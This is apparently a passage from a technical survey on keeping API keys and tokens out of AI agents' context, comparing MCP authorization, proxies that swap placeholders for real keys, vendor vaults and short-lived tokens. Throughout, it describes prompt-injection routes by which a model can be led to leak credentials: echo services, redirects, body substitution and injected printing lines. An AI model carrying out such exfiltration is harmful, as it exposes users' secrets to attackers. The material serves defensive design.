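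The ban was hard to follow at first. In November 2025, *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) criticized the version then in force for prohibiting passthrough without giving servers a standard way to log in to the next service. The post argues that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice.

GitLab's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, a report about one project that forwarded tokens, describes two alternatives to forwarding them. The server can use a service account, a login that belongs to the program rather than a person. This complies with the specification, but requests to the next service no longer identify the user. The server can instead run its own OAuth login for each user, which keeps the user's identity but takes more work to build.

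A revision dated 25 November 2025, eight days after peteski22's post, introduced URL mode, a standard way to start that second login. This addresses much of the complaint, but the server now has to store access tokens for all its users, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

The revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls it a decisive security-hardening pass. The revision keeps the ban on passthrough. One change is to how a client identifies itself to an authorisation server it has never dealt with. Clients used to register automatically, but the preferred method in MCP is now for them to publish a description of themselves at a web address.

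If an authorisation server's reply identifies the server that sent it, the client must also check that the login began at that server. This stops a malicious authorisation server from collecting codes that a legitimate one issued.

The specification has required the `resource` field since June 2025, but WorkOS says that programmers still widely omit it and the server's check on incoming tokens. The shop can test a server it depends on by sending it a valid access token for another service, which the server should refuse.

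### How a user hands over a secret without typing it into the chat

All of this assumes that the vault already holds the credential. When it doesn't, the harness needs to give the user a place to enter it outside the conversation, because a credential typed into the conversation would go straight into the context.

If the outside service supports OAuth, the user doesn't have to hand over a secret. To connect the payment company, the shop's owner clicks a link, signs in on the payment company's own page, and approves a list of permissions. The payment company then issues an access token to the tool's server. The owner's password goes only to the payment company, and the only thing that needs to appear in the conversation is that the account is connected.

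Some services offer only an API key, and the courier company may be one of them. MCP's URL mode is useful for these services. Elicitation is MCP's term for a server asking the user for more information in the middle of a job. In form mode, the client displays a form and sends the answers back to the server. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* notes that these answers pass through both the client and the model's context. MCP therefore forbids servers to use forms for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials.

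In URL mode, the server sends the client a web address and a short message. The client shows the user the full address and opens it only if she agrees. She types the courier's key into a page on the server's website, and the server stores it under her identity for later calls. The client sends back only the word "accept", which means she agreed to open the page. She may have closed it without typing anything, so the server has to check its own records before it continues.

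The client must open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading what the user types. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification accepts one of Apple's built-in browser views on an iPhone but rejects another, WKWebView. The web address must not contain a credential or give access to anything by itself, which rules out signed URLs. An agent that controls a browser is a harder case because it could see the page in a screenshot.

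The link creates a new opportunity for phishing. Say Alice and Bob both use the bookkeeping company's server. Alice asks to connect a payment account, gets a link, and sends it to Bob. He recognises the bookkeeper's website, signs in to his own payment account and approves. Unless the server checks that the same person started and finished the login, Alice's assistant will now be connected to Bob's account. The server can check this by sending whoever opens the link to its own page first, and comparing the account signed in there with the one that made the request.

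URL mode works only if the client supports it, and many still don't. Vercel surveyed the documentation, release notes and code of ten clients in August 2026. VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cloudflare's Agents SDK supported URL mode. It was documented for Claude Code, but there was an open bug report about it failing. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI accepted forms, but their support for other modes wasn't specified. Goose and Vercel's own AI SDK handled only forms, while Gemini CLI and Claude.ai supported neither mode.

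Support may spread, since the Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agents, has adopted both modes from MCP. For now, a server whose client lacks URL mode shouldn't fall back on a form. It can instead ask the user to add the key through the server's website before she starts.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. When it needs a key, it calls a tool with a name for the entry and a reason for the request. The user types the key into a masked prompt, which hides the characters, and OpenClaw's gateway, the program that runs the agent, writes the key directly to a secret store. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the key never enters the chat, the transcript or the model's context.

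How OpenClaw handles a saved entry depends on how the store classifies it. OpenClaw never displays a "protected secret" again after saving it, even to an administrator, and the secret does nothing until a setting refers to it or a proxy uses it. The store also holds "agent-readable" values, which OpenClaw passes as plain text to commands that the agent runs. The agent can print these values, so the model can read a key saved in this category, however carefully the user entered it.

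Lu (2025), in *IACT*, describes an unusual variant for the kragent.ai system. When the agent needs a secret for a one-off job, it builds a small temporary web app for the user to type the secret into. The app keeps the secret in memory, does the job, and loses the secret when it closes. The model doesn't read the secret, but it directs the building of the program that receives it. A prompt injection could lead the model to add a line that saves the secret to a file or sends it elsewhere. The user would see an ordinary text box with or without that line, which is a good reason to prefer a credential prompt whose code the agent can't change.

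### Where the design breaks

#### A tool that can send any request

Developers often write one tool that sends any web request, with the address, headers and body as arguments, to avoid writing a separate tool for each job. If the tool attaches the courier's API key to every request, a planted instruction can make the model send a request to an attacker's website, which gives the attacker the key even though the model never sees it.

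Restricting the key to the courier's own address is a large improvement, but the tool can still reach every function the courier offers. One of those may be a page that lists the account's API keys or creates a new one, and the reply would bring the key into the context. Redirects can also send the key to someone else. If the courier's server replies that a page has moved, the tool may repeat the request at the new address. When that address belongs to someone else, some web libraries remove the standard authorisation header but still send a custom header that holds an API key.

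A server in a cloud data centre can also usually reach an internal address that supplies temporary cloud credentials to programs on the same machine. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that a malicious server could trick an MCP client into fetching this address during an OAuth login. A tool that lets the model send general web requests makes the attack easier, because the model can fetch the address itself and read the reply. Cloud companies often require a special header on these requests, but this offers little protection if the model can write headers.

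For the shop's courier bookings, the developer should write the request's address and type into the code and let the model fill in only the parcel details. Code that the model writes itself can send any request the sandbox allows, so it needs a different kind of protection.

#### Error messages that contain too much

A good query can still fail, and the error may include the connection string. Developers have a reason to pass such errors on in full, since a model can often use the details to fix the problem. Lu's design deliberately adds raw stack traces (detailed crash reports) to the context. It also keeps API keys in the environment of the process that runs the tools. Each choice is sensible on its own, but a crash report that included the process's environment would put the keys in the context.

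Pydantic's documentation has a milder example of the habit. When a web service rejects the agent's output, the sample code sends the service's entire reply to the model and asks it to try again. A reply like "subject missing" is harmless, but one that repeats the request's headers can expose credentials to the model.

One sentence is usually enough for the model to respond to an error. For the order lookup, "order number not valid", "no such order" and "database unavailable, try later" would cover nearly everything. The tool can remove any credentials from the full error, write it to a log that the model cannot read, and return a reference number so that staff can find it. LangChain has a place for programmers to substitute their own error messages. Catching unexpected errors there is also worthwhile, because they are the most likely to contain a whole connection string.

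#### A local server whose settings the agent can read

MCP's advice that local servers read keys from their environment works well for an assistant that can only call tools. But a coding agent can usually also open files and run commands. If it runs under the same user account as the server, it can bring the courier's key into its context with one command, either by opening the settings file that holds the key or, on many systems, by reading the running server's environment.

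Auth0's Chiarelli writes that secrets can safely be on the same machine as an agent, and even be readable by the same process, provided they don't enter the model's context. This is true of the shop's support assistant, which has no tool for reading files. The condition is hard to guarantee for an agent that can run commands. The operator can run the server under a separate account or on another machine, or keep the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the settings file.

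#### One administrator account for everyone

Giving the tool the database's administrator login prevents permission errors, but it also lets the tool read and change every row. In PostgreSQL, such an account ignores row-level limits, so only one condition in one query keeps customer 208 from seeing everyone else's orders.

An outside service can have the same problem. Suppose a staff member is allowed to view invoices but not delete them, and she uses an assistant whose access token can do both. She can exceed her permissions just by asking the assistant to delete an invoice, and the deletion will go through unless the tool checks what she is allowed to do. Choubey, whose company Composio sells a service that holds credentials for agents, makes a related point in *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* (2026) that a thief who extracts such a token can use all of its permissions, not only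 those appropriate to the user.

Where each person has her own account with a service, the tool should normally use an access token she has approved, so that the service applies her permissions. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a client to start with permission to read and request more when a server refuses an action for lack of scope, which gives the user another chance to say no.

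The shop's customers don't have database accounts, so the tool has to use the `order_reader` login for all of them. Sharing this login is acceptable because it can read only four columns, plus the two used for searching, and the database filters the rows for each request. The database's log will show the same login every time, so the tool should keep its own record of which customer each lookup was for.

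## Placeholders replaced with real keys at the network boundary

A tool such as `get_order` works because a developer knew in advance what the assistant would need to look up. An agent that writes its own code is harder to plan for. Suppose a storm closes the courier's depot, and the shop's manager asks the assistant to move each of forty parcels to the cheapest alternative collection slot. The shop has a tool that books one parcel, but none that lists free slots, compares prices and changes an existing booking. The courier's API can do all of this, and the model can write a twenty-line script that uses it, or run the courier's command-line program if there is one.

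Either way the code needs the courier's API key, and such programs usually read their key from an environment variable. If the real key is stored there, code can easily print it into the model's context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's service for hosting agents, describes this flaw in the service's first design. Code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment.

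The usual fix is to set the variable to a placeholder, a dummy string, instead of the real key. After a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy outside it replaces the placeholder with the key.

### One request, from the script to the courier

The part of the script that changes the bookings might look like this:

```python
key = os.environ["COURIER_API_KEY"]
for b in bookings:
    requests.patch(
        f"https://api.courier.example/v1/bookings/{b.id}",
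        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {key}"},
        json={"collection": b.new_slot},
    )
```

A script that uses the placeholder is otherwise identical to one that has the real key. Before the session starts, the shop saves the real key in a vault and records that only `api.courier.example` may receive it.

1. The sandbox starts with `COURIER_API_KEY` set to a placeholder, say `ph_7f3a9c`.
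2. The script puts the placeholder in the authorisation header and sends the request.
3. The sandbox has no other route to the internet, so the request goes to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request.
5. It compares the destination with the hosts recorded for this key.
6. The destination matches, so the proxy swaps `ph_7f3a9c` for the real key.
7. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the courier, checks the courier's certificate, and forwards the request.
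8. The reply returns through the proxy to the script, which prints the new collection times. The harness adds them to the context.

HTTPS is designed to prevent the decryption in step 4. A program that connects to the courier normally expects a certificate for the courier's name, signed by an authority the program trusts. The operator therefore adds the proxy's own signing authority to the sandbox's trusted list, so that the script accepts a certificate the proxy issues in the courier's name. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, part of the documentation for its OpenShell sandbox, the proxy can replace the placeholder only if it can read the request this way. Otherwise the placeholder goes out unchanged.

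A certificate authority that the sandbox trusts for every hostname could be used to impersonate any website to the code inside. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that limits this risk by creating a new authority for each job and restricting it to the hosts that have keys.

Traffic can be forced through the proxy in step 3 in several ways. Ghosh's sandbox is a small virtual machine without a network card, which can exchange data only with a program on the host computer. In *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), the Mac's operating system refuses every outgoing connection except those to the proxy's own port. The key would stay secret even without this confinement, because a script that bypassed the proxy would carry only the placeholder, which the courier would reject. Confinement matters for the other data the script could send, such as customers' addresses.

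### Tying a key to its host

Step 5 provides most of the key's protection. Without it, a planted instruction could cause the real key to be sent to an attacker's server, as it could with a tool that can send any request.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends a list of allowed hosts, but describes an "unrestricted" setting for programs that contact hosts nobody can list in advance. The courier's API has one address, so the shop has no reason to use that setting.

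OpenAI separates the hosts a sandbox can reach from the hosts that can receive a given key. For example, the script may need to download a software library from a public site, which should never get the courier's key.

It also matters where in the request the placeholder appears. Anthropic lets the operator allow replacement in the headers, the body or both, and the default is both. Suppose the courier's bookings have a notes field, and a planted instruction makes the script write the placeholder there. If replacement in the body is on, the proxy fills in the real key and the courier saves it with the booking. The next time the assistant reads that booking, the key enters its context. Most services expect the key in a header, so the shop can turn off replacement in the body without losing anything.

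Restricting a key to one host can still allow too much. Zhao gives the example of a GitHub access token that a company provides for work on its own repositories. The same host, `api.github.com`, also accepts requests to publish a public page, so an agent could use the token to post the company's code there. Zhao's proxy therefore replaces a placeholder only if the host, the type of request and the start of the path all match a rule. It simplifies the path first, because `/repos/acme/../../gists` starts like an allowed path but leads to `/gists`. A request outside the rules gets an error.

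For the courier, such rules could permit only reading slots and changing bookings. They would block the page that lists the account's API keys, which a limit on the host alone can't do.

Zhao ran 80 attacks, some of which abused an approved host. All of them succeeded against an unprotected setup and none succeeded against Aegis OS. When Zhao switched off any one component, the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded again. Because Zhao designed both the attacks and the defence, these results are good evidence that the rules work as intended, but weaker evidence that they would stop attacks Zhao didn't think of.

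In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a local credential broker that carries out the web request or remote login itself, within a fixed format. The agent gets permission for a narrow action rather than a key or placeholder. This makes the design similar to a server's prepared tools, with some of their inflexibility. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it.

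### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Docker do it

OpenAI's *Shell* guide describes a tool that lets a model run commands in a container. A developer can attach `domain_secrets`, each with a domain, a name and the real value. Code in the container receives only the name, and a helper program next to the container applies the value for the approved domain. OpenAI states that the values don't persist on its API servers, so the developer still needs somewhere to keep them. The newer vaults for OpenAI's Agents API also store the key.

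Anthropic introduced its version in two stages. The first, described in April 2026, keeps OAuth access tokens for MCP servers in a vault. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call. Neither the sandbox nor the harness handles the credential. Anthropic considered giving each token fewer permissions instead, but that approach assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and the assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

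Anthropic handles Git separately. It uses the repository's access token to copy the repository when the sandbox starts, and "wires" the token into the sandbox's Git remote, the setting for where Git sends changes. Git can then fetch and send changes from inside the sandbox without the agent handling the token. The post doesn't specify where the token is after that.

None of this helped with command-line programs that expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced placeholder variables for these programs. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, uses the variables to let agents run its command-line program and upload files.

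Docker's sandboxes run on the developer's own computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the key normally stays in the operating system's password store (the keychain), and code in the sandbox sees the text `proxy-managed` instead. For services that Docker or an add-on has defined, the proxy overwrites the authorisation header, whatever the code put there. For other services, users can set up a custom secret with its own placeholder.

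| System | Where the key is kept | What code in the sandbox sees | What limits the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `domain_secrets` | With the developer, who supplies it to the container | A name such as `$API_KEY` | The domain set for it |
| OpenAI, vaults | OpenAI's vault | A placeholder | Exact host names, over HTTPS on two permitted ports |
| Anthropic, MCP connections | Anthropic's vault | Nothing | The MCP server's address |
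| Anthropic, environment variables | Anthropic's vault | A placeholder | A host list, unless unrestricted; headers, body or both |
| Docker, defined services | The user's keychain | `proxy-managed` | The domains listed for the service |
| Docker, custom secrets | The user's computer | A placeholder | Domains the user sets; anywhere in the request |

The systems also differ in how quickly they adopt a new key, which matters after a leak. Anthropic passes a replacement to running sessions on their next call. With OpenAI, the developer has to start a new session, because the old sandbox keeps the old key. Docker applies a change immediately if the secret belongs to one sandbox, but a change to a secret shared by all sandboxes reaches only those created afterwards. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the courier, so the shop has to do that separately.

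A proxy can protect only the keys that the operator gives it. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that a `.env` file in a shared project folder stays readable inside the sandbox, even in a mode that prevents the agent from changing the folder. Ghosh's sandbox leaves such files out when it copies the project, and does not start if any remaining file contains the value of a key it protects.

Logins can also put a real credential inside the sandbox. An add-on for Docker's sandboxes can have the real OAuth token passed through to the code, and signing in from inside a third-party agent's sandbox stores the real token there.

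The OpenAI and Anthropic documentation and Docker's *Architecture* give no figure for the delay a proxy adds. The delay is probably small compared with the seconds a model takes to write a script. Anthropic reports that the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60% after it moved the harness out of the container, but that figure doesn't measure the proxy's delay. The wait fell because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start.

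### 1Password gives the real value to a program

In May 2026, the password manager company 1Password (2026) announced a connection to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that keeps credentials out of the model's context in a different way. In *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex*, Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026) explain that Codex can create a set of environment variables and list their names through a local MCP server, but the server never returns their values. When the finished application runs, it reads the real values from a `.env` file that 1Password provides without writing them to disk.

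Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* adds that the user must first authenticate or approve the access, and that the values last only for that run or session. In 1Password's demonstration, Codex builds an online bookshop that takes payments through Stripe. The code contains placeholders, and a person enters the real Stripe key in 1Password.

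The bookshop program can read its copy of the key, because it has to send the key to Stripe, and Codex wrote that program. A planted instruction could lead Codex to add a line that prints the key at startup. If Codex runs the program to test it, the key comes back as a tool result. Other programs under the same user account may also be able to read the key from the running program, as with a local MCP server. Whether they could open the `.env` file depends on how 1Password identifies the program trying to open it, which Kromhout van der Meer and Menke don't explain.

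With a placeholder, the same added line would print only the placeholder. But a program that has the real value can do things that a proxy makes difficult, such as logging in to a database. 1Password's approach seems reasonable for code that a developer reads before running it, but it is a poor choice for a script that an agent writes and runs unattended.

### Sixteen probes of one product

Kenney and colleagues tested whether this kind of boundary holds in their employer's Corvic Security Vault. Corvic gives the code in the sandbox the name of a connection instead of a placeholder.

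Kenney and colleagues ran the test twice, once with a connection to GitHub and once with a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of every probe in advance. The positive control, a request to the connection's own host, had to succeed. The negative controls, requests to other hosts, had to arrive without the key. A test needs both kinds of control because a sandbox with no internet access would pass every negative control.

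Inside the sandbox, the testers searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They also inspected the headers of a request to GitHub before sending it. They found no key. Requests to the internal addresses where two cloud companies supply credentials got no answer within six seconds.

All 16 probes gave the expected security result. Only the FRED connection failed, because its key went into a header instead of the web address, but the testers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it leaked. NVIDIA's proxy can insert a key into a web address, so the mistake was in the configuration, not the general method.

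The search in the FRED run could have missed a key stored under an ordinary variable name. It relied on known prefixes and suspicious variable names, but FRED's keys are plain 32-character strings with no prefix. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can miss unfamiliar formats.

They list several things they did not test:

- chains of redirects
- DNS rebinding, in which a host name points to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to another when the proxy connects
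- capture of the credentials that renew an OAuth login
- the state of MCP sessions
- tools that control a browser
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over

They also didn't repeat the probes or run them under heavy load.

### When the approved service repeats the key

Kenney and colleagues tried three echo services, which are websites that reply with whatever headers they receive. None of the three was approved for the key, so the test does not show what happens when an approved host repeats the key in its reply.

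This happens in OpenAI's own example for `domain_secrets`, where the approved domain is httpbin.org, an echo service. The prompt tells the model to call it with the secret in the authorisation header and report what it sees. The helper program adds the real value, httpbin sends it back, and the reply goes to the container.

OpenAI says that raw values don't appear in the context. In this example, that is true only if something removes the value from the reply, and the guide doesn't describe such a step. A developer can check whether the value reaches the context by running the example, which uses the harmless value `debug-secret-123`.

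NVIDIA states that its proxy doesn't change the content of replies. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so a key echoed in a reply would presumably reach the sandbox. Anthropic also warns that when a program uses a stored secret to obtain a temporary access token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in full. It advises making that exchange elsewhere and storing the resulting token in the vault.

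Ghosh has the most thorough protection against a service returning the key in its reply. The proxy searches the headers and body of each reply for the key, in its original form and in Base64 and three other common encodings, and blanks it out. It asks the service not to compress replies, since the proxy couldn't find the key in compressed data. It also refuses requests for part of a file, which could return the key in two pieces.

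This search is more reliable than the general filters discussed earlier because the proxy looks for one exact string. False alarms should therefore be rare. But the search would miss the key if a service returned it backwards.

Few couriers run an echo service, but many APIs have a debugging page or error message that repeats the request. Before the shop approves a host, it can look for these by sending a few deliberately broken requests with a test key. Rules on paths, like Zhao's, can then block any page that repeats the key.

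### Redirects

A redirect is less risky when a tool holds a placeholder than when it holds the real key. If the courier's server redirects the script to another website, the script makes a new request containing the placeholder, and the proxy checks the new host, so the other website doesn't get the key.

Systems handle an unreplaced placeholder differently. Anthropic sends it on unchanged, which discloses nothing useful and gives developers a clue that the host isn't on the list. NVIDIA rejects a request if its proxy finds a placeholder it can't replace. Ghosh's proxy blocks a placeholder that appears outside its approved place in any traffic the proxy can read, and records the attempt.

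Redirects can leak the real key in two ways. A proxy that follows redirects itself, instead of returning them to the script, could send the real key to the new host. The second leak affects services like FRED that take the key in the web address. The proxy puts the real key into that address, and a server that redirects the request often copies the part containing the key into the new address. The redirect then brings the key back into the sandbox, and the script sends it to wherever the redirect points. Ghosh's search of reply headers would catch this second leak, because the new address arrives in a header.

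Ghosh also closes the DNS rebinding gap. The proxy looks up a host name once and connects to the address it checked.

### Requests signed with the secret

A proxy can replace a placeholder only where the program sends the secret itself. Many Amazon Web Services (AWS) requests never contain the secret. The program uses it to compute a signature, under a scheme called Signature Version 4:

signature = HMAC(*k*, *r*)

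Here *r* is a summary of the request, including the time and address, and *k* is derived from the secret key, date, region and service name. HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret key and compares the results.

If the script computes the signature from a placeholder, it won't match the signature AWS computes from the real key, and AWS refuses the request. The proxy can't fix this by replacing the placeholder with the real key, because the placeholder doesn't appear in the request. Anthropic lists programs that compute signatures this way as unsuitable for its placeholder variables. OpenAI advises developers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the operation as a tool, as described in the previous section.

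NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a proxy that re-signs AWS requests. A script signs its requests as usual, but with dummy credentials. The proxy discards that signature, computes a new one with the real key, and forwards the request. To include the body in the signature, the proxy has to hold the whole body in memory, and it rejects bodies over 10 MiB. For larger uploads, the operator can have the proxy sign only the headers. The proxy can't re-sign uploads in which each chunk has its own signature.

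SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, also proves possession of a key by signing. Docker connects the sandbox to the user's SSH agent, a small program on their computer that stores private keys and signs on request. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but any process there can request a signature, as Docker points out, and so log in to any server that accepts the key and is allowed by the network rules. The feature is on by default, so a developer whose SSH key gives access to the shop's main server should probably turn it off.

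### Programs and protocols that the proxy can't read

Some programs accept only one particular certificate or public key from their server, a practice called certificate pinning. They reject the proxy's certificate even if the rest of the sandbox trusts it. Operators of microsandbox, another sandbox for running agents' code, can put the domains these programs connect to on a bypass list. The connection then works, but the proxy can't read it to replace the placeholder, so the service receives the placeholder instead of the real key.

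Docker's *Troubleshooting* warns that if a user replaces the sandbox's list of trusted certificates with a company's own, programs stop trusting the proxy and their requests fail. According to Anthropic, programs that check a key's format at startup may also reject a placeholder before sending anything. Docker's custom secrets let the user choose a placeholder that matches the expected format.

Databases are a bigger gap for the shop. The proxies described here replace keys only in HTTP requests, and a PostgreSQL connection doesn't use HTTP. Docker sends non-HTTP traffic through a separate proxy that enforces the network rules but adds no credentials. In PostgreSQL's standard login, the program proves that it knows the password without sending it, so even a proxy that could read the connection would find no placeholder to replace, just as with AWS signatures. The proxy would have to log in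 to the database itself and pass the queries along. For order lookups, `get_order` already avoids the problem.

### One store with every key in it

A proxy that adds keys for many agents has to obtain all of those keys. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta admits that his own company's product creates a database of every user's access tokens, which he calls a high-value target. He cites Kenneth Hartman's proposed internet standard for credential brokers, which rates a break-in at the broker as critical. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, a program that holds API keys for dozens of AI providers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026.

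Hartman's draft recommends giving the agent a short-lived access token with narrow permissions and keeping the proxy as a fallback. Posta argues for the reverse, because a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. The draft would tie each token to its sender, but most services, including GitHub, don't check that the sender matches. Posta's company sells the proxy, but that doesn't affect the point about GitHub.

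Hartman and Posta both split the broker into parts. Hartman has one component decide whether to allow a request and another handle the credential. In Posta's product, the component that stores the encrypted tokens can't decrypt them by itself, and a separate service has to approve each use. A small shop is unlikely to build such a system. It can use a vault run by OpenAI or Anthropic, which means trusting one more company with the courier's key. Or it can run a proxy on its own computer, which it then has to keep secure.

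## Short-lived credentials and signed URLs

A proxy can't insert a key for every program. NVIDIA's proxy can't re-sign an upload in which each chunk has its own signature, and none of the proxies described so far can log in to a PostgreSQL database. If the shop's assistant writes a script that uploads photos of damaged parcels to Amazon's storage in signed chunks, the script needs a working secret key, and code in the sandbox can print that key.

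The shop can still choose which key the script gets. A key that can only add files to one folder and that stops working after 15 minutes is much less useful to a thief than the key to the shop's whole Amazon account.

### Three ways for a broker to give access

A credential broker is a service between agents and other services that supplies credentials on the agents' behalf. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three ways a broker can work. It can act as a proxy and add the key to the agent's requests. It can use the long-lived key to get a short-lived access token and give that to the agent, which then contacts the service directly. Or it can give the agent the long-lived key and schedule it to be revoked when the task ends.

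| | Proxy | New short-lived token | Long-lived key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A working credential, for seconds or minutes | The real key |
| Delay | An extra hop on every request | One request to the broker | None |
| Compatible services | Any, if the proxy understands their requests | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any |
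| Damage if stolen | Minimal | Whatever the token permits until it expires | Everything the key permits until revocation |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the main approach. The big cloud companies already issue them on a massive scale, and the broker has nothing more to do after handing one over. He reserves the proxy for services that can't issue short-lived tokens or can't check who is presenting one.

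He discourages the third model because the key keeps working indefinitely if revocation fails. The model is also awkward for a small business. If the shop's website uses the same key to book couriers, revoking it after a task also stops the website's bookings, so each task would need its own key.

To get a token, the agent sends the broker a signed request stating the service, action and resource, and how long it needs the token. In Hartman's example, an agent asks for 60 seconds to post a weekly summary in one Slack channel. The request also gives a reason, but the broker must ignore it when deciding, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman keeps the reason only for investigators. The broker approves routine requests automatically and refers riskier ones to a person.

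Sixty seconds is shorter than some services allow. Hartman lists AssumeRole as the mechanism for Amazon, and the temporary AWS keys it issues last at least 15 minutes. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour.

Hartman also treats the proxy as the only one of the three models with a single point of failure, which seems too generous to short-lived tokens. He requires the broker to refuse every request if the part that issues credentials goes down, and agents can't renew their tokens. With 60-second tokens, all the agents would stop within about a minute of the broker failing.

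Hartman's draft is an individual proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has not endorsed. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no second version seems to have appeared.

### Exchanging a broad access token for a narrow one

Each large cloud provider has its own method of issuing short-lived credentials. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, defines a general method.

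Say a member of staff, Mia, has connected the assistant to the payment company with an access token that can read payments and send refunds. She asks for a chart of July's refunds, and the model writes a script to draw it. The script only needs to read. If the payment company supports token exchange, the harness can get a suitable token like this:

1. The harness sends Mia's access token to the payment company's authorisation server. It adds the address where the script will use the new token and the scope it wants, here `payments.read`.
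2. The harness proves its own identity, for example with a client secret.
3. The authorisation server checks both and decides whether this harness may have such a token.
4. The server replies with a new access token and, normally, its lifetime. If the scope differs from the one requested, the reply has to include it.
5. The harness puts the new token in the sandbox and keeps Mia's outside.

The new token in Jones and colleagues' main example lasts one minute. It is still a bearer token, so a thief could read the shop's payments until it expired, but couldn't send a refund. The standard lets a server skip step 2, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals one access token could then exchange it for others.

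The exchange doesn't cancel Mia's original token. Revoking the original later may not cancel the new token, which is another reason to keep the new one short-lived.

A token request can also cover more access than intended, because the new token carries every requested scope at every requested service. If the harness requests `read` and `write` at two services, the token carries four permissions, even if the script only reads from one service and writes to the other. The harness can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

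The new token can record that the assistant is acting for Mia, which the standard calls delegation. A field named `act` identifies the assistant, so the payment company can tell from its log whether she or the assistant sent a refund. With what the standard calls impersonation, the company sees only Mia.

Token exchange works only if the authorisation server accepts the first token, and many servers do not. Posta points out that a company's own login system cannot obtain a GitHub token by exchange. Instead, each user has to approve access in a browser, and some program then has to store the token GitHub issues.

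### What a thief needs when a token is tied to a key

A one-minute bearer token still works for anyone who gets it within the minute. Proof of possession makes the token useless without a private key that the sender never transmits. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe one version for OAuth in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*:

1. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may see.
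2. When the client asks for an access token, it attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and that it has signed with the private key.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token tied to that public key.
4. For each later request, the client signs a new proof. This one covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the access token.
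5. The service checks the signature, checks that the token belongs with this public key, and compares the proof with the request. It refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

A thief who has only the access token can't produce the proof in step 4. The thief also needs the private key, or a way to run code that can use it.

DPoP is therefore a good defence against leaks from the forgotten debugging lines that Chen and colleagues found in many agent skills. A printed access token is harmless without the private key, which is probably stored somewhere else.

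Binding a token to a private key is a weaker defence against a prompt injection that controls the sandbox. If the key is a file in the sandbox, a malicious script can send out both the token and the key, and Hartman accepts this as a remaining risk. If a separate program holds the key and does the signing, the script can't copy the key but can still request signatures. Fett and colleagues discuss the equivalent attack on a web browser and consider it out of scope, because there is probably no feasible defence once malicious code is running inside the client.

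Such code could also create proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service recently supplied.

The proof also covers only part of the request. For a refund, the amount would normally be in the request's body, which the client doesn't sign. Fett and colleagues kept the signed part small and rely on HTTPS to protect the rest, because programs that relay an HTTP message can change its form slightly.

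### Where the July 2026 drafts differ

According to Hartman, one weakness of short-lived tokens is that the agent holds a real credential in memory. He doesn't distinguish the harness's memory from the sandbox's, though code the model writes can print only what is in the sandbox.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agent" as a program that works with a model, which is roughly what a harness is. It requires the program to have credentials that expire, and the model to have no access to them or to any credentials for tools. A short-lived token in the harness meets this rule, but the same token in the sandbox probably doesn't, since the model can write code that prints it.

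Kasselman and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, AWS and Okta, also call static API keys an antipattern for identifying agents. These keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't show which program is using them. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own document, according to the draft's status page. Adoption gives the work more standing than Hartman's proposal, though it is not yet a standard.

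*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) combines a short-lived token with a proxy. The agent gets a token that works only at a "delegation server", which holds the user's real credentials, makes the request and returns the reply. In Sweeney's example, the token permits at most ten calls to list or read files in one Google Drive folder. Sweeney recommends that tokens last 15 minutes and allows no more than an hour.

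Because every request goes through the delegation server, revocation is fast. The server must reject a revoked token within one second and any tokens derived from it within five. Hartman's agents contact services directly, so a revoked token can keep working while a service relies on an earlier decision to accept it.

Sweeney's claim that this leaves a compromised agent with nothing to exfiltrate is true of the user's Google credentials, but not of the delegation token and its DPoP key, which the agent holds. Malicious code could send both to an attacker, who could then make requests through the server until the token expired or the user revoked it.

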